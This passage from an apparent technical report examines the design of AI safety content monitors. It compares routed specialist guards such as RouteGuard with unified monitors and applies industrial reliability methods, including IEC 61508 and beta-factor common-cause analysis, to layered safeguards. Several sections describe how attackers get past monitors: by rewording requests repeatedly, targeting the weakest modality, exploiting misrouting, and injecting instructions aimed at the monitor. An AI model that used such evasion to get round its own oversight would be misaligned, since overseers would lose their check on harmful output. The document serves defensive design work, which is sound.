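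How well a monitor works seems to depend on the subject. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tested 19 text monitors across eight domains, found that they had different strengths. For instance, LLM Guard did best on social media.

RouteGuard has five expert models, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Each has 0.6 billion parameters and outputs the violations it detects in its own field, or "none". A larger model, the router, first selects which experts should examine each conversation. The system's verdict includes every violation they detect. If the router selects no experts, which Mo and colleagues call the null route, the system treats the conversation as safe.

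The training and test data consist of 32,460 conversations from nine datasets, relabelled with 15 categories of harm. Three language models agreed on the labels for 20,133 conversations, and human annotators chose the labels for the rest. The table compares F1 scores for identifying the harms in each expert's field.

| Field | 0.6B expert | 0.6B single model | 8B single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
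| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

The agent-safety expert beat a single model more than ten times its size. A separate model may have helped so much because records of an agent's actions look unlike ordinary conversations. For social risks and non-violent misconduct, the large single model was better than the small expert.

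The complete system's advantage is much smaller. With an 8-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard scored 72.2% F1 at naming harms, against 71.8% for the best single model. The scores for separating safe from unsafe conversations, the task that matters for blocking, were 91.5% and 91.4%.

The gain was clearer on two datasets that Mo and colleagues kept out of training. RouteGuard scored 53.0% at naming harms, while the best single model scored 46.4%. On the safe-or-unsafe decision, RouteGuard's F1 was 66.3%, compared with 36.9% for a single 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. But a single model built on Llama Guard 3 reached 66.1%, so the choice of base model mattered as much as the division into experts.

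#### Real and nominal specialisation

Mo and colleagues also tested whether the experts' different training mattered, or whether any five models behind a router would have done as well. They trained five more models of the same size, each on all 15 categories, differing only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. To train a router for these models, they tried every group of a given size on each conversation and recorded which group's combined answer was closest to the truth.

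With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, the best two of the near-identical models slightly outperformed RouteGuard on average F1 across categories, but RouteGuard scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter router. The near-identical models gained little from the better router, presumably because they differed so little from each other.

Separate parameters alone therefore do not turn five models into specialists. RouteGuard's experts are specialised because each learned a different task. A capable router can exploit these differences, but they also make a weak router more harmful. If every model covers all 15 categories, sending a conversation to the wrong one makes little difference. But an expert trained to answer "none" outside its own field will probably miss harm in a conversation that should have gone to another expert.

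### Modular guardrails for robots

The most general argument for modules comes from robotics. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider robots that use large pretrained models to interpret scenes, plan tasks and sometimes control movement. Such a robot has to respect physical limits, make plans that are sensible in context, and behave as the people around it expect. They claim that no safety mechanism can meet all these requirements in open-ended settings if it lies entirely inside the robot's main model or covers only one level of the system. For example, a collision filter can't detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, while a language model might detect that danger but can't react fast enough to prevent a collision.

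The proposed design is modular in two senses. External modularity separates the guardrail from the model it monitors. The two should share no parameters or training objectives, and as little training data as possible. Internal modularity divides the guardrail into parts with "non-overlapping safety responsibilities", which engineers can test, update and replace individually. One layer estimates risks, a "decision gate" rejects unsuitable plans, and an "action gate" changes or stops dangerous movements.

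In one of their scenarios, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects near children might reject the plan and leave the robot standing still, holding the pan. If the gates share information, the action gate can keep the pan a metre from the child, instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision, and the robot can put it down safely.

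Kim and colleagues object that a single end-to-end guardrail would have to learn all of this from data. Tasks, surroundings and safety requirements change after training, so developers would have to keep updating the model or adding other components around it. Real-world data also contains very few catastrophic failures, so the model would get the least training on the most serious cases.

Only part of this argument counts against a unified content monitor. OMNIGUARD is a separate model from the one it protects, so a unified monitor can meet much of the requirement for external modularity. The shortage of catastrophic examples also affects specialised monitors that learn from data, and dividing the data among them may leave each with even fewer examples. The action gate avoids this shortage because engineers can specify a safe distance or a joint limit directly, but they have no comparable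 formula for a harmful joke or a fraudulent voice message.

Kim and colleagues argue from scenarios and existing research rather than new experiments, so they show why a modular design might be safer, but not by how much. They acknowledge that guardrails built on large pretrained models may share training data with the models they check, and so may fail on the same cases. Two modules of one guardrail could have the same problem.

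### Updating one module at a time

Updating a monitor can damage it badly. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) gave three text monitors further training on 2,000 harmless examples of ordinary instructions and answers. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero, and it produced irrelevant text instead. WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. The test had only 20 harmful prompts. The extra training also had nothing to do with classifying harm, so a careful update should do less damage.

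With separate modules, a bad update to the audio monitor would leave the image monitor intact. But Hossain and colleagues attribute the severity of the collapse to specialisation. They suggest that safety monitors concentrate the distinction between harmful and harmless content in a few internal signals, which further training easily disrupts. The evidence for this explanation is limited because only Granite Guardian collapsed completely. If this explanation is right, specialised monitors might be damaged more easily by a bad update, although the damage would stay within one monitor.

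Mo and colleagues tested the more common task of adding a new kind of harm by introducing their five fields one after another. For each new field, they trained a new RouteGuard expert, left the old experts unchanged, and retrained the router on a 20% sample from all the fields. They also trained the single models on each new field in turn. The single models became worse at naming harms overall, while RouteGuard kept more of its accuracy. Part of this advantage may come from the router's sample, which included old material as well as new. The modules are also not fully independent, since every new expert requires a change to the router that all the others rely on.

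A single monitor can learn new tasks without forgetting much if it is retrained carefully. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small general text monitor on 1,000 safety cases rewritten in several formats, including conversations and records of AI agents' actions. This raised the monitor's F1 on agent records from 9.8% to 66.4%, while its average F1 on ordinary prompts and answers fell by only 0.35 points.

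### Routing and the weakest specialist

The main objection to specialised monitors is that each works alone, so an attacker who can express the same request in several forms will choose the form that the weakest monitor checks. The system's average accuracy therefore overstates how well it protects against such an attacker.

Unified monitors also have weak points. The catch rates measured by Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker would get past OMNIGUARD-7B far more often with video than with audio. A monitor can also have weak points within one modality. TextGuard, which was trained only on English, had an F1 of 86% in English and 56% in Hindi. With specialised monitors, a developer can at least strengthen the weakest part separately once testing has found it.

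Routing adds a source of failure that a unified monitor doesn't have. Suppose that the router fails to send a share *r* of harmful content to the right specialist, which then lets it through, and that the specialists miss a share *s* of what they do receive. The total miss rate is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*.

If *r* is 10% and *s* is 5%, the system misses 14.5%. Even perfect specialists could not bring the miss rate below 10%.

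RouteGuard's accuracy depends on its router. Mo and colleagues connected the same five experts to simpler routers. One that compared each conversation with its nearest training examples gave 71.3% accuracy on the safe-or-unsafe decision, compared with 89.2% for RouteGuard's 4-billion-parameter router. The router is also a single point of failure for the whole system because it can choose the null route, which means that no expert inspects the conversation. In those cases the router acts as a unified monitor, and nothing else checks its decision that the conversation is safe.

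Content that reaches the wrong specialist may receive almost no protection. Pham and colleagues tested PolicyGuard-4B, a monitor for violations of stated policies, and found an F1 of 87.6% on a benchmark of such violations but only 7.1% on a benchmark of agent records. Their retrained general monitor scored 64.8% and 66.4% on the same two benchmarks. The specialist was far better in its own field, but a system would need a reliable router to benefit from that.

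Sorting by modality should be easier than sorting by harm, because software can usually tell a picture from a sound file without judging whether either is dangerous. But a screenshot of a typed threat is an image file with harmful text, and a video may contain speech, captions and pictures. The sorter has to extract each part and send it to a monitor that can interpret it. It can also send ambiguous content to several monitors, which reduces the risk of misrouting.

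## The case for overlapping monitors of different kinds

Engineers who protect refineries, railways and nuclear plants would probably object both to a single unified monitor and to specialised monitors that never check each other's work. In their view, a critical function should not rest on one channel, and redundant channels should differ to protect against faults that similar ones would share. For an AI product, this would mean overlapping monitors of different kinds, any of which can block content.

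This view comes with formulas, scoring methods and decades of failure records, which AI monitoring mostly lacks. But the numbers are for hardware, and trained models fail differently.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety-instrumented system consists of sensors that detect a dangerous condition, a logic solver that decides whether to act, and final elements, such as valves, that carry out the decision. The system rarely has to act. Engineers call each dangerous condition that requires it to act a "demand" and measure the system by its probability of failure on demand. For a safety monitor, every harmful item is a demand, so the nearest equivalent is the miss rate.

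IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that face demands only rarely, the levels correspond to these probabilities:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

On these numbers alone, MiShield, which missed 8% of harmful image sets, would just reach SIL 1. GPT-5.4 missed 24% and would not. A SIL claim also requires evidence about how the developers specified, built and tested the system.

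The scale stops at 0.001%, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Part 6 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (draft third edition, 2025) describes this limit as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. An operator who needs a lower probability of failure has to add another safety system.

Reliability figures alone cannot justify a single channel, because the standard also sets requirements for hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults that a subsystem can have and still work. A single channel has a fault tolerance of zero, however rarely it fails. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) explains that, under Norway's petroleum industry rules, an operator that needs more than one barrier must keep them sufficiently independent, so that a single event cannot disable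 several at once.

### Root causes and coupling factors

Such an event produces a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that after almost five decades of work the field has no generally accepted definition of the term. IEC 61508 uses it for concurrent failures of two or more separate channels that result from one or more events and make the whole system fail.

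Suppose two pressure sensors back each other up, but both connect to a vessel through the same small pipe. If solids plug the pipe, neither sensor can detect high pressure. The solids are the root cause of the failure, and the shared pipe is the coupling factor, the reason both sensors failed together. A technician who calibrates both sensors wrongly would also disable them, and the coupling factor would then be the shared technician or procedure.

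Root causes and coupling factors have different remedies. A filter that keeps solids out of the shared pipe addresses the root cause, and would help even if there were only one sensor. Giving each sensor its own pipe removes the coupling factor. This doesn't make either sensor more reliable, but it lets one work when the other's pipe is blocked.

The failures do not have to happen at the same moment. Rausand describes gas detectors in a room that has become humid. They may fail at very different times, but a leak will go unnoticed if it happens after the last detector has failed and before anyone tests them. Similarly, two AI monitors could become outdated at different times as people adopt new slang.

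Engineers usually exclude cascading failures, in which one failure causes the next. If one monitor crashes and its traffic overloads the other, making the two models more different will not help, because what the second monitor needs is spare capacity.

### How shared causes limit the gain from a second channel

The beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s, is the most common way to quantify this. It starts with λ, the rate of dangerous undetected failures. These failures, such as a stuck valve, would prevent the device from acting, and only a periodic test reveals them. T is the time between tests.

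At time *t* after a test, one channel has a hidden fault with probability of about λ*t*. This rises steadily from zero to λT, so the average over the interval is

λT/2.

If λT is 0.02, the channel fails on 1% of demands. Two independent channels in a 1oo2 arrangement, where either can act alone, fail together only if both have a hidden fault. The probability of that is (λ*t*)², which averages

(λT)²/3,

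or about 0.013%. This is slightly more than 1% × 1%, because both channels are most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before the next test.

Fleming's model splits the failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ, where β is the fraction of a channel's failures that also strike its partner. The independent parts combine as before. The common part disables both channels at once, so it behaves like a single component and contributes βλT/2. The average probability of failure on demand for the pair is therefore approximately

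((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With λT = 0.02 and β = 10%, the independent part is 0.011% and the common part is 0.10%, a total of 0.11%. The second channel makes the system 9 times as reliable as a single channel, instead of 75 times, and the pair drops from the SIL 3 range to SIL 2. The table shows the effect of other values of β.

| β | Pair fails on | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013% of demands | 75-fold |
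| 1% | 0.023% | 43-fold |
| 5% | 0.062% | 16-fold |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9-fold |
| 20% | 0.21% | 5-fold |
| 100% | 1% | none |

Even a small β matters because two channels so rarely fail at the same time from independent causes. At β = 10%, shared causes account for about 90% of the pair's failures. A pair can be at most 1/β times as reliable as one channel, so a β of 10% limits the improvement to a factor of ten, even if the channels hardly ever fail independently.

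Adding more channels of the same kind does not remove this limit. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the common part is the same for 1oo2 and 2oo3, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. Adding a third channel, where any of the three can act, would reduce the 0.11% only to about 0.10%. Assuming that every channel fails can be too pessimistic, since some shared causes disable only two channels out of three, and other models allow for that. A third channel that differs from the first two is more likely to survive than the beta-factor model suggests.

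The model also works poorly when the channels differ greatly in quality. Engineers usually put the geometric mean of the failure rates into the formula, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider adequate only if the rates are of the same order of magnitude. If a strong monitor misses 0.1% of harmful content and a weak one misses 40%, the geometric mean is 2%. With β = 10%, the formula gives a combined miss rate of at least 0.2%, but if either monitor can block, the pair can't miss more than the 0.1% that the strong monitor misses alone.

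### Estimating beta

Few plants have enough failures of their own to calculate β, so engineers usually estimate it with a checklist. Annex D of IEC 61508-6 has 37 questions, each asking whether the plant uses a particular defence. They cover:

- separation of the channels (5 questions)
- diversity and redundancy (9)
- complexity, design and experience (6)
- analysis of failures and feedback of data (3)
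- procedures and the human interface (8)
- competence, training and safety culture (2)
- control of the environment (3)
- environmental testing (1)

A "yes" earns that question's points, and a higher total gives a lower β. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, β can range from 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements. When engineers estimate β for failures that automatic self-tests can detect, the scoring also gives credit for those tests.

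Rausand and Lundteigen report several criticisms of the checklist. Some questions are hard for even the equipment's designers to answer, and nobody has explained where the scores come from. Improving one or two answers may leave β unchanged, so the checklist gives designers little reason to make small improvements. It also gives heavy credit for diversity, yet some industries avoid diverse equipment because it is more complex and people make more mistakes when maintaining it.

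An older checklist, Humphreys's from 1987, shows how much can depend on the way people work. It gives a β of about 30% to a system rated worst on every factor and about 0.1% to one rated best on every factor. Similar equipment contributes 3.5 percentage points of the 30%, and poor procedures contribute 6. These weights also come from expert judgement.

Field data is less favourable than Annex D. Hauge and colleagues, mostly from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They used the failure descriptions and discussions with operating staff to separate independent failures from common-cause ones. The table gives their results for dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected.

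| Equipment | Failures | Failures in common-cause events | New suggested β | β in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

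All seven suggested values exceed 10%, the highest value Annex D can give for sensors and final elements. In the worked example, raising β from 7% to 15% roughly doubles the pair's failure probability, from 0.08% to 0.16%. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. But the results varied greatly between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. An average from six installations is therefore a rough guide to any particular plant.

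Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, argues instead that Annex D's estimates are often too cautious and lead companies to add unnecessary safety features. But the thesis also found that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failures in historical railway data, whereas the standard emphasises design defences. If the same is true of AI monitors, buying two different models will reduce common-cause failures less than expected when one team configures and updates both.

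### The dispute over the EPR reactor

In 2009, nuclear regulators in Britain, France and Finland objected to the control systems of the EPR. This pressurised water reactor, designed by the French company AREVA, has control systems for normal operation and safety systems that take over if conditions become abnormal. A safety system that protects against control system failure should not fail along with the control system. According to the French regulator ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), the original design did not meet this requirement because the two kinds of system were so heavily interconnected.

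The British regulator, HSE, had set out more detailed objections that April in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), a letter to AREVA and the power company EDF. It questioned the reliance on two computer platforms that the same company had originally developed. Teleperm XS ran the main protection system, and SPPA-T2000 provided backup protection. Teleperm XS also ran one of the systems that controlled and limited the reactor in normal operation, so a fault in the platform could disable both that system and the main protection.

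The companies claimed that the main protection system would fail on one demand in 100,000 and the backup on one in 10,000. They claimed that both would fail together on one demand in a billion, which is the product of the two probabilities. Multiplying them is justified only if the systems fail independently. If one in a hundred of the main system's failures also disabled the backup, the pair would fail on one demand in 10 million, a hundred times as often as claimed.

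HSE compared this with Sizewell B, a British reactor with a computerised main protection system and a secondary one that used hardware instead of software. The claim for the pair was one failure in 10 million demands for the most frequent faults. The EPR's designers were claiming a failure rate 100 times lower for two computer systems, one of which, as far as HSE knew, did not meet the nuclear industry's standards for protection systems. HSE asked them to consider a hardware backup like the one planned for the Olkiluoto 3 reactor in Finland.

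AREVA responded to the joint statement by saying that the regulators had not called the reactor's safety into question, but the companies agreed to change the design. In France, EDF duplicated some of the backup platform's protection functions on Teleperm XS, so that they would remain available if SPPA-T2000 failed during certain accidents. ASN (2012) then lifted its reservations.

The regulators objected to shared platforms and connections without needing to find a specific fault first. Years later, MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), a statement by a group of national regulators, reported no significant design issues with Teleperm XS. Independence was meant to protect against faults nobody had found. An operator of two AI monitors has even more reason for this caution, since nobody can list in advance every harmful input a model will misjudge.

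But the same regulators warned against assuming that an extra system always makes a plant safer. In their experience, incorrect maintenance and calibration caused most common-cause faults, and every additional system has to be maintained and calibrated too. They supported backup systems as long as these did not make the design too complex. A second AI monitor also adds thresholds and updates to manage, and more false alarms.

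HSE also objected that less critical systems could send commands to more critical ones, whereas British practice was usually to allow communication only in the other direction. AI monitors cannot fully follow this practice because they have to read what the user and the protected model write, and that text may contain instructions intended to influence the monitor. An operator can at least keep each monitor from seeing the other's verdict, which it might otherwise copy.

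### Where the analogy breaks down

Annex D covers only common-cause failures related to hardware. A valve that worked in January can be stuck by June, and testing and repair restore it. A monitor's misses do not accumulate like this. It may have missed the same kind of scam since its release, and restarting it will not fix this. So although a monitor's miss rate resembles a probability of failure on demand, the failure rate λ and the test interval T have no direct equivalents.

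Such misses are systematic failures, whose probability, according to IEC, "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling them, and a developer who meets them all may treat the numerical target as met. A monitor's reliability on a particular set of test inputs is easy to measure, but the result applies only to similar inputs.

Copying a β from Annex D would be especially misleading for identical monitors. Identical valves seldom break at the same time, so their β can be as low as a few per cent. But two copies of a model normally misjudge the same inputs, so β for these errors is close to 100%. Physically separating the copies earns points in Annex D but does not reduce these shared errors. Using different monitors therefore matters more than using different valves, because a second monitor improves what the pair can recognise only if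 it differs from the first.

If one monitor misses a share *m* of harmful content, and a second misses a share *q* of what the first missed, the pair misses *mq*, whatever causes their errors. If each misses 10% overall and their errors are independent, *q* is also 10% and the pair misses 1%. If *q* is 50%, the pair misses 5%. An operator needs to measure *q*, and later evidence on software versions and AI monitors gives some idea of how high it can be.

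People who want harmful content from an AI system can keep rewording a request until it passes, whereas pressure in a vessel doesn't adapt to evade the sensors. Suppose that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. An attacker would need 10 attempts on average to get past a monitor that misses 10%, and 100 to get past a pair that misses 1%. If *q* is 50%, the pair misses 5% and the average is 20. An attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer attempts than these averages. Overlap slows the attacker and gives the operator more chances to notice, but it doesn't set a limit on the damage.

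IEC 61508 gives little guidance on adversaries. It requires developers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but leaves other requirements on the subject to separate security standards (IEC, 2026). Its numbers apply to equipment that breaks or contains mistakes, not to equipment that someone is trying to defeat.

These objections weaken the numbers more than they weaken the principle of using different channels. IEC lists redundancy and diversity among the ways to control failures, including software failures, and notes that nobody knows how to prove that reasonably complex safety software is fault-free. The same is true of trained models. The industrial evidence therefore supports overlapping monitors of different kinds as a design principle, but we can't use it to predict how much they will improve safety.

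### Standards for AI in safety functions

New standards have not filled this gap. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the final text of parts 1, 2 and 3 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but the parts were still in development then. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected publication date of early 2027.

The new edition addresses AI more directly. The draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, divides AI software into three technology classes. Broadly, developers can build and review class I software with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate set of methods yet. The standard applies to class I, and to class II when combined with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification for AI. For class III, the draft says only that safety integrity levels can apply to the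 hardware that runs the software. A monitor with billions of trained parameters probably belongs in class II at best.

IEC has added requirements on common-cause failures to part 2, which covers hardware, and a guidance annex on data-driven systems to part 3, which covers software. In the 2025 draft of part 6, Annex D gained methods for estimating β for circuit boards and complex semiconductors, but it still concerns hardware and so gives no β for two trained models. Govardhan Rao criticises the existing method for this reason and calls for defences that address AI and other new technologies.

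Guidance written specifically for AI is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. TS 22440 will turn this guidance into requirements. DIN, the German standards body, describes its first part as a companion to existing functional-safety standards, and BSI lists security threats and machine learning within the specification's scope. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

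These documents mainly concern machinery, vehicles and industrial plants. Someone developing a content monitor for a chatbot could borrow their methods, but would not find in them a target miss rate for harmful text or a recommended β for two language models.

### Coupling factors between AI monitors

The search for coupling factors transfers to AI monitors more easily than the numbers do. The table lists features that two monitors might share, adapted from some of the similarities that Rausand and Lundteigen list.

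| Shared feature | Industrial equivalent | How both monitors could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Same design and software | The original model represents a dialect or type of image poorly, and safety training does not correct it |
| Training data | Same source of specifications | Annotators labelled one kind of scam as harmless |
| Teacher model | Same instructor | Both monitors learned the teacher's mistaken explanations |
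| Policy text | Same required function | The policy omits a kind of harm, so both monitors correctly apply an incomplete rule |
| Input preprocessing | Same interface | A transcriber drops a crucial word before either monitor sees the text |
| Hosting | Same location and hardware | One outage or overload stops both |

Some shared causes of failure are easier to remove than others. An operator can put the monitors on different hosts, which protects against outages but not against misjudged content. To avoid a shared preprocessing error, one audio monitor could use the transcript while the other works directly from the recording. If both used the transcript, a single transcription error could make both fail, just as one plugged pipe can give two pressure sensors the same wrong reading.

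The policy text is harder to diversify. If two monitors follow different policies, they will disagree about content even when both work perfectly, and the operator will have to decide which policy to follow. So most operators will want to keep one policy. They can have a second team review it for omissions, since using different models will not reveal a harm that the policy leaves out.

Monitors with different names can share an origin. OMNIGUARD and GuardReasoner-Omni both started from Qwen2.5-Omni, so an operator who ran both would have two sets of safety training on top of one base model. Their teacher models for images also came from the Qwen family, although the two monitors had unrelated teachers for text and audio.

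Overlap can't compensate when both monitors are weak on the same kind of content. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, OMNIGUARD-7B caught 26% of harmful videos and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 8%. If either could block a video, the pair would catch between 26% and 34%, depending on how many videos both caught.

OMNIGUARD-7B caught 8% of harmful combinations of a safe text and a safe image, and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 73%, so together they would catch between 73% and 81%. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B is useful here mainly because it is much better, and adding OMNIGUARD-7B to it would gain at most 8 percentage points. To find where a pair falls within its range, a developer needs to know which items each monitor missed, which average scores do not show.

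Two monitors could differ more deeply if one used simpler technology, much as Sizewell B used hardware to back up its computers. A language model could, for example, work alongside a filter that compares files with a list of known harmful images. The filter shares no base model, teacher or training data with the language model, so it would add redundancy for images on the list, but it couldn't recognise new ones.

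Operators also need to watch for coupling factors that appear after installation. The railway and nuclear evidence suggests that maintenance can matter more than design, and a team could easily make the same mistaken threshold or policy change to two very different monitors on the same day. Updating one monitor first and testing it on known harmful examples before changing the other would keep such a mistake from disabling both.

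## Whether separately built monitors miss the same inputs

A second monitor adds more protection the less its misses overlap with those of the first. Software engineers have studied overlapping failures since the 1980s by asking separate teams to write the same program. Similar measurements for language models and AI safeguards are recent and few.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose that two monitors check the same inputs and that either can block. If they miss harmful inputs at rates p₁ and p₂, both will miss a share

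p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here r is the correlation between their misses. A tester calculates it by writing 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch, then correlating the two columns. The first term is the joint miss rate if the monitors fail independently, and the second is the effect of shared misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that the formula is exact provided both monitors judge the same inputs.

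If each monitor misses 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × r. With r = 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%, so the second monitor catches slightly less than half of what the first one misses.

| Correlation of misses | Pair misses, if each misses 10% | Pair misses, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the weaker pair's joint miss rate and multiplies the stronger pair's by 11. The beta factor has a similar effect on industrial sensors.

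A low correlation can also be misleading when one monitor is much better than the other. Suppose one misses 3% and the other 40%, and the weaker monitor misses everything the stronger one does. The weaker monitor is useless as a backup, but r is only about 0.22, the highest value that such unequal miss rates allow. The share of a monitor's misses that its backup also misses is a safer measure. It is 100% here, and 55% for the pair with 10% miss rates and r = 0.5.

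### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee proposed a mathematical explanation for shared failures, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) sets it out in detail. The explanation starts from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that teams might have written for the task fails on x. For monitors, θ(x) would be the probability that a randomly chosen monitor misses a harmful input x.

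Suppose that two teams have no contact at all. The probability that both of their monitors miss a given input is then θ(x) × θ(x). To find the joint miss rate, we average this over all harmful inputs:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the square of the average miss rate, which is the joint miss rate that independence would give. The second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult. So even completely separate development produces, on average, more joint misses than independence predicts, except in that case.

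For example, half of all harmful messages might use slang and half technical language. Suppose a monitor has an 18% chance of missing each slang message and a 2% chance of missing each technical one, or 10% overall. Two such monitors both miss 3.24% of the slang messages and 0.04% of the technical ones. That averages 1.64%, instead of the 1% that multiplying their overall miss rates would give. The difference of 0.64% is the variance in the chance of a miss across messages.

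A miss by one monitor is evidence about the input. A harmful message has a 50% chance of being in slang. If one monitor misses it, that chance rises to 90%, so the second monitor's chance of missing it rises from 10% to 16.4%.

Littlewood and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which every program handles 99% of cases correctly and all the failures fall in the remaining 1%. A single program fails on 0.58% of cases. Two programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently. Harmful content may well be similar, in that any competent monitor catches the large majority of items but a few items confuse nearly all monitors.

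### Choosing monitors with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams work in the same way. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller considered what happens if they use different methods, so that an input that is hard for a program built by method A may be easy for one built by method B. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

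*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses the same equation for AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. For example, a second type of monitor might have the opposite weakness, missing 2% of slang messages and 18% of technical ones. It would also miss 10% overall, but a pair with one monitor of each type would miss only 0.36%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

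This is the theoretical argument for choosing different kinds of monitors, and it suggests choosing ones that have difficulty with different inputs. The same inputs may still be hard for two monitors from different companies. A transcript-based audio monitor and a sound-based one are more likely to complement each other, because different recordings are hard for each.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether deliberate diversity is worthwhile. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find errors in the requirements.

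Negative covariance is possible but not guaranteed. Ghanem notes that the covariance is positive or zero if one kind of difficulty makes an input harder for both systems. A blurred photograph or a message in a rare language, for example, is probably harder for any monitor. Both models describe averages over all the programs that teams might write, so neither can predict how a particular pair will behave.

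### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases and compared its answers with those of another version they presumed correct. Versions failed on the same inputs so much more often than they would have by chance that Knight and Leveson could firmly reject independence.

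The same data shows that combining versions greatly reduced failures, although many engineers, especially in the United States, took this result as a reason not to use diverse software. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that a single version failed on an average of 698 cases per million. Systems that decided by majority vote among three versions (2oo3) failed on an average of 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had been equally reliable and had failed independently, these systems would have failed on about 1.5 cases per million, a nearly 480-fold improvement.

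Individual systems varied widely around these averages. Some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so a developer with one excellent program could have made things worse by letting two poor ones outvote it. When any one monitor can block an input, adding a monitor can't increase misses, because the system still stops everything it would have stopped without it.

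In every controlled experiment Littlewood and colleagues knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions, sometimes by a wide margin. In one experiment from 1985, a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. These experiments often used students and small programs, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial software, let alone to trained models.

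### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Several versions cost more than one, so a fair comparison would give the single version the same budget. Hatton (1997) made that comparison in *N-version design versus one good version* and judged diverse versions "significantly superior" even to a single state-of-the-art version, especially where failure is expensive. Hatton argued that three ordinary versions gain more from voting than one version gains from extra effort, even though their failures overlap.

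Littlewood and colleagues replied in 2000 that Hatton's argument depends on how the benefit of voting changes as the versions improve. To test this, they removed the worst versions from Knight and Leveson's data one at a time, which imitates a better development process.

| Worst versions removed | Single version, failures per million | 2oo3, failures per million | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
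| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19-fold |
| 1 | 354 | 32 | 11-fold |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7-fold |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47-fold |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92-fold |

The improvement fell at first but then rose well above its original level, which broadly supports Hatton. But the last row is uncertain, because an average of 0.18 failures in a million tests leaves very few joint failures to count.

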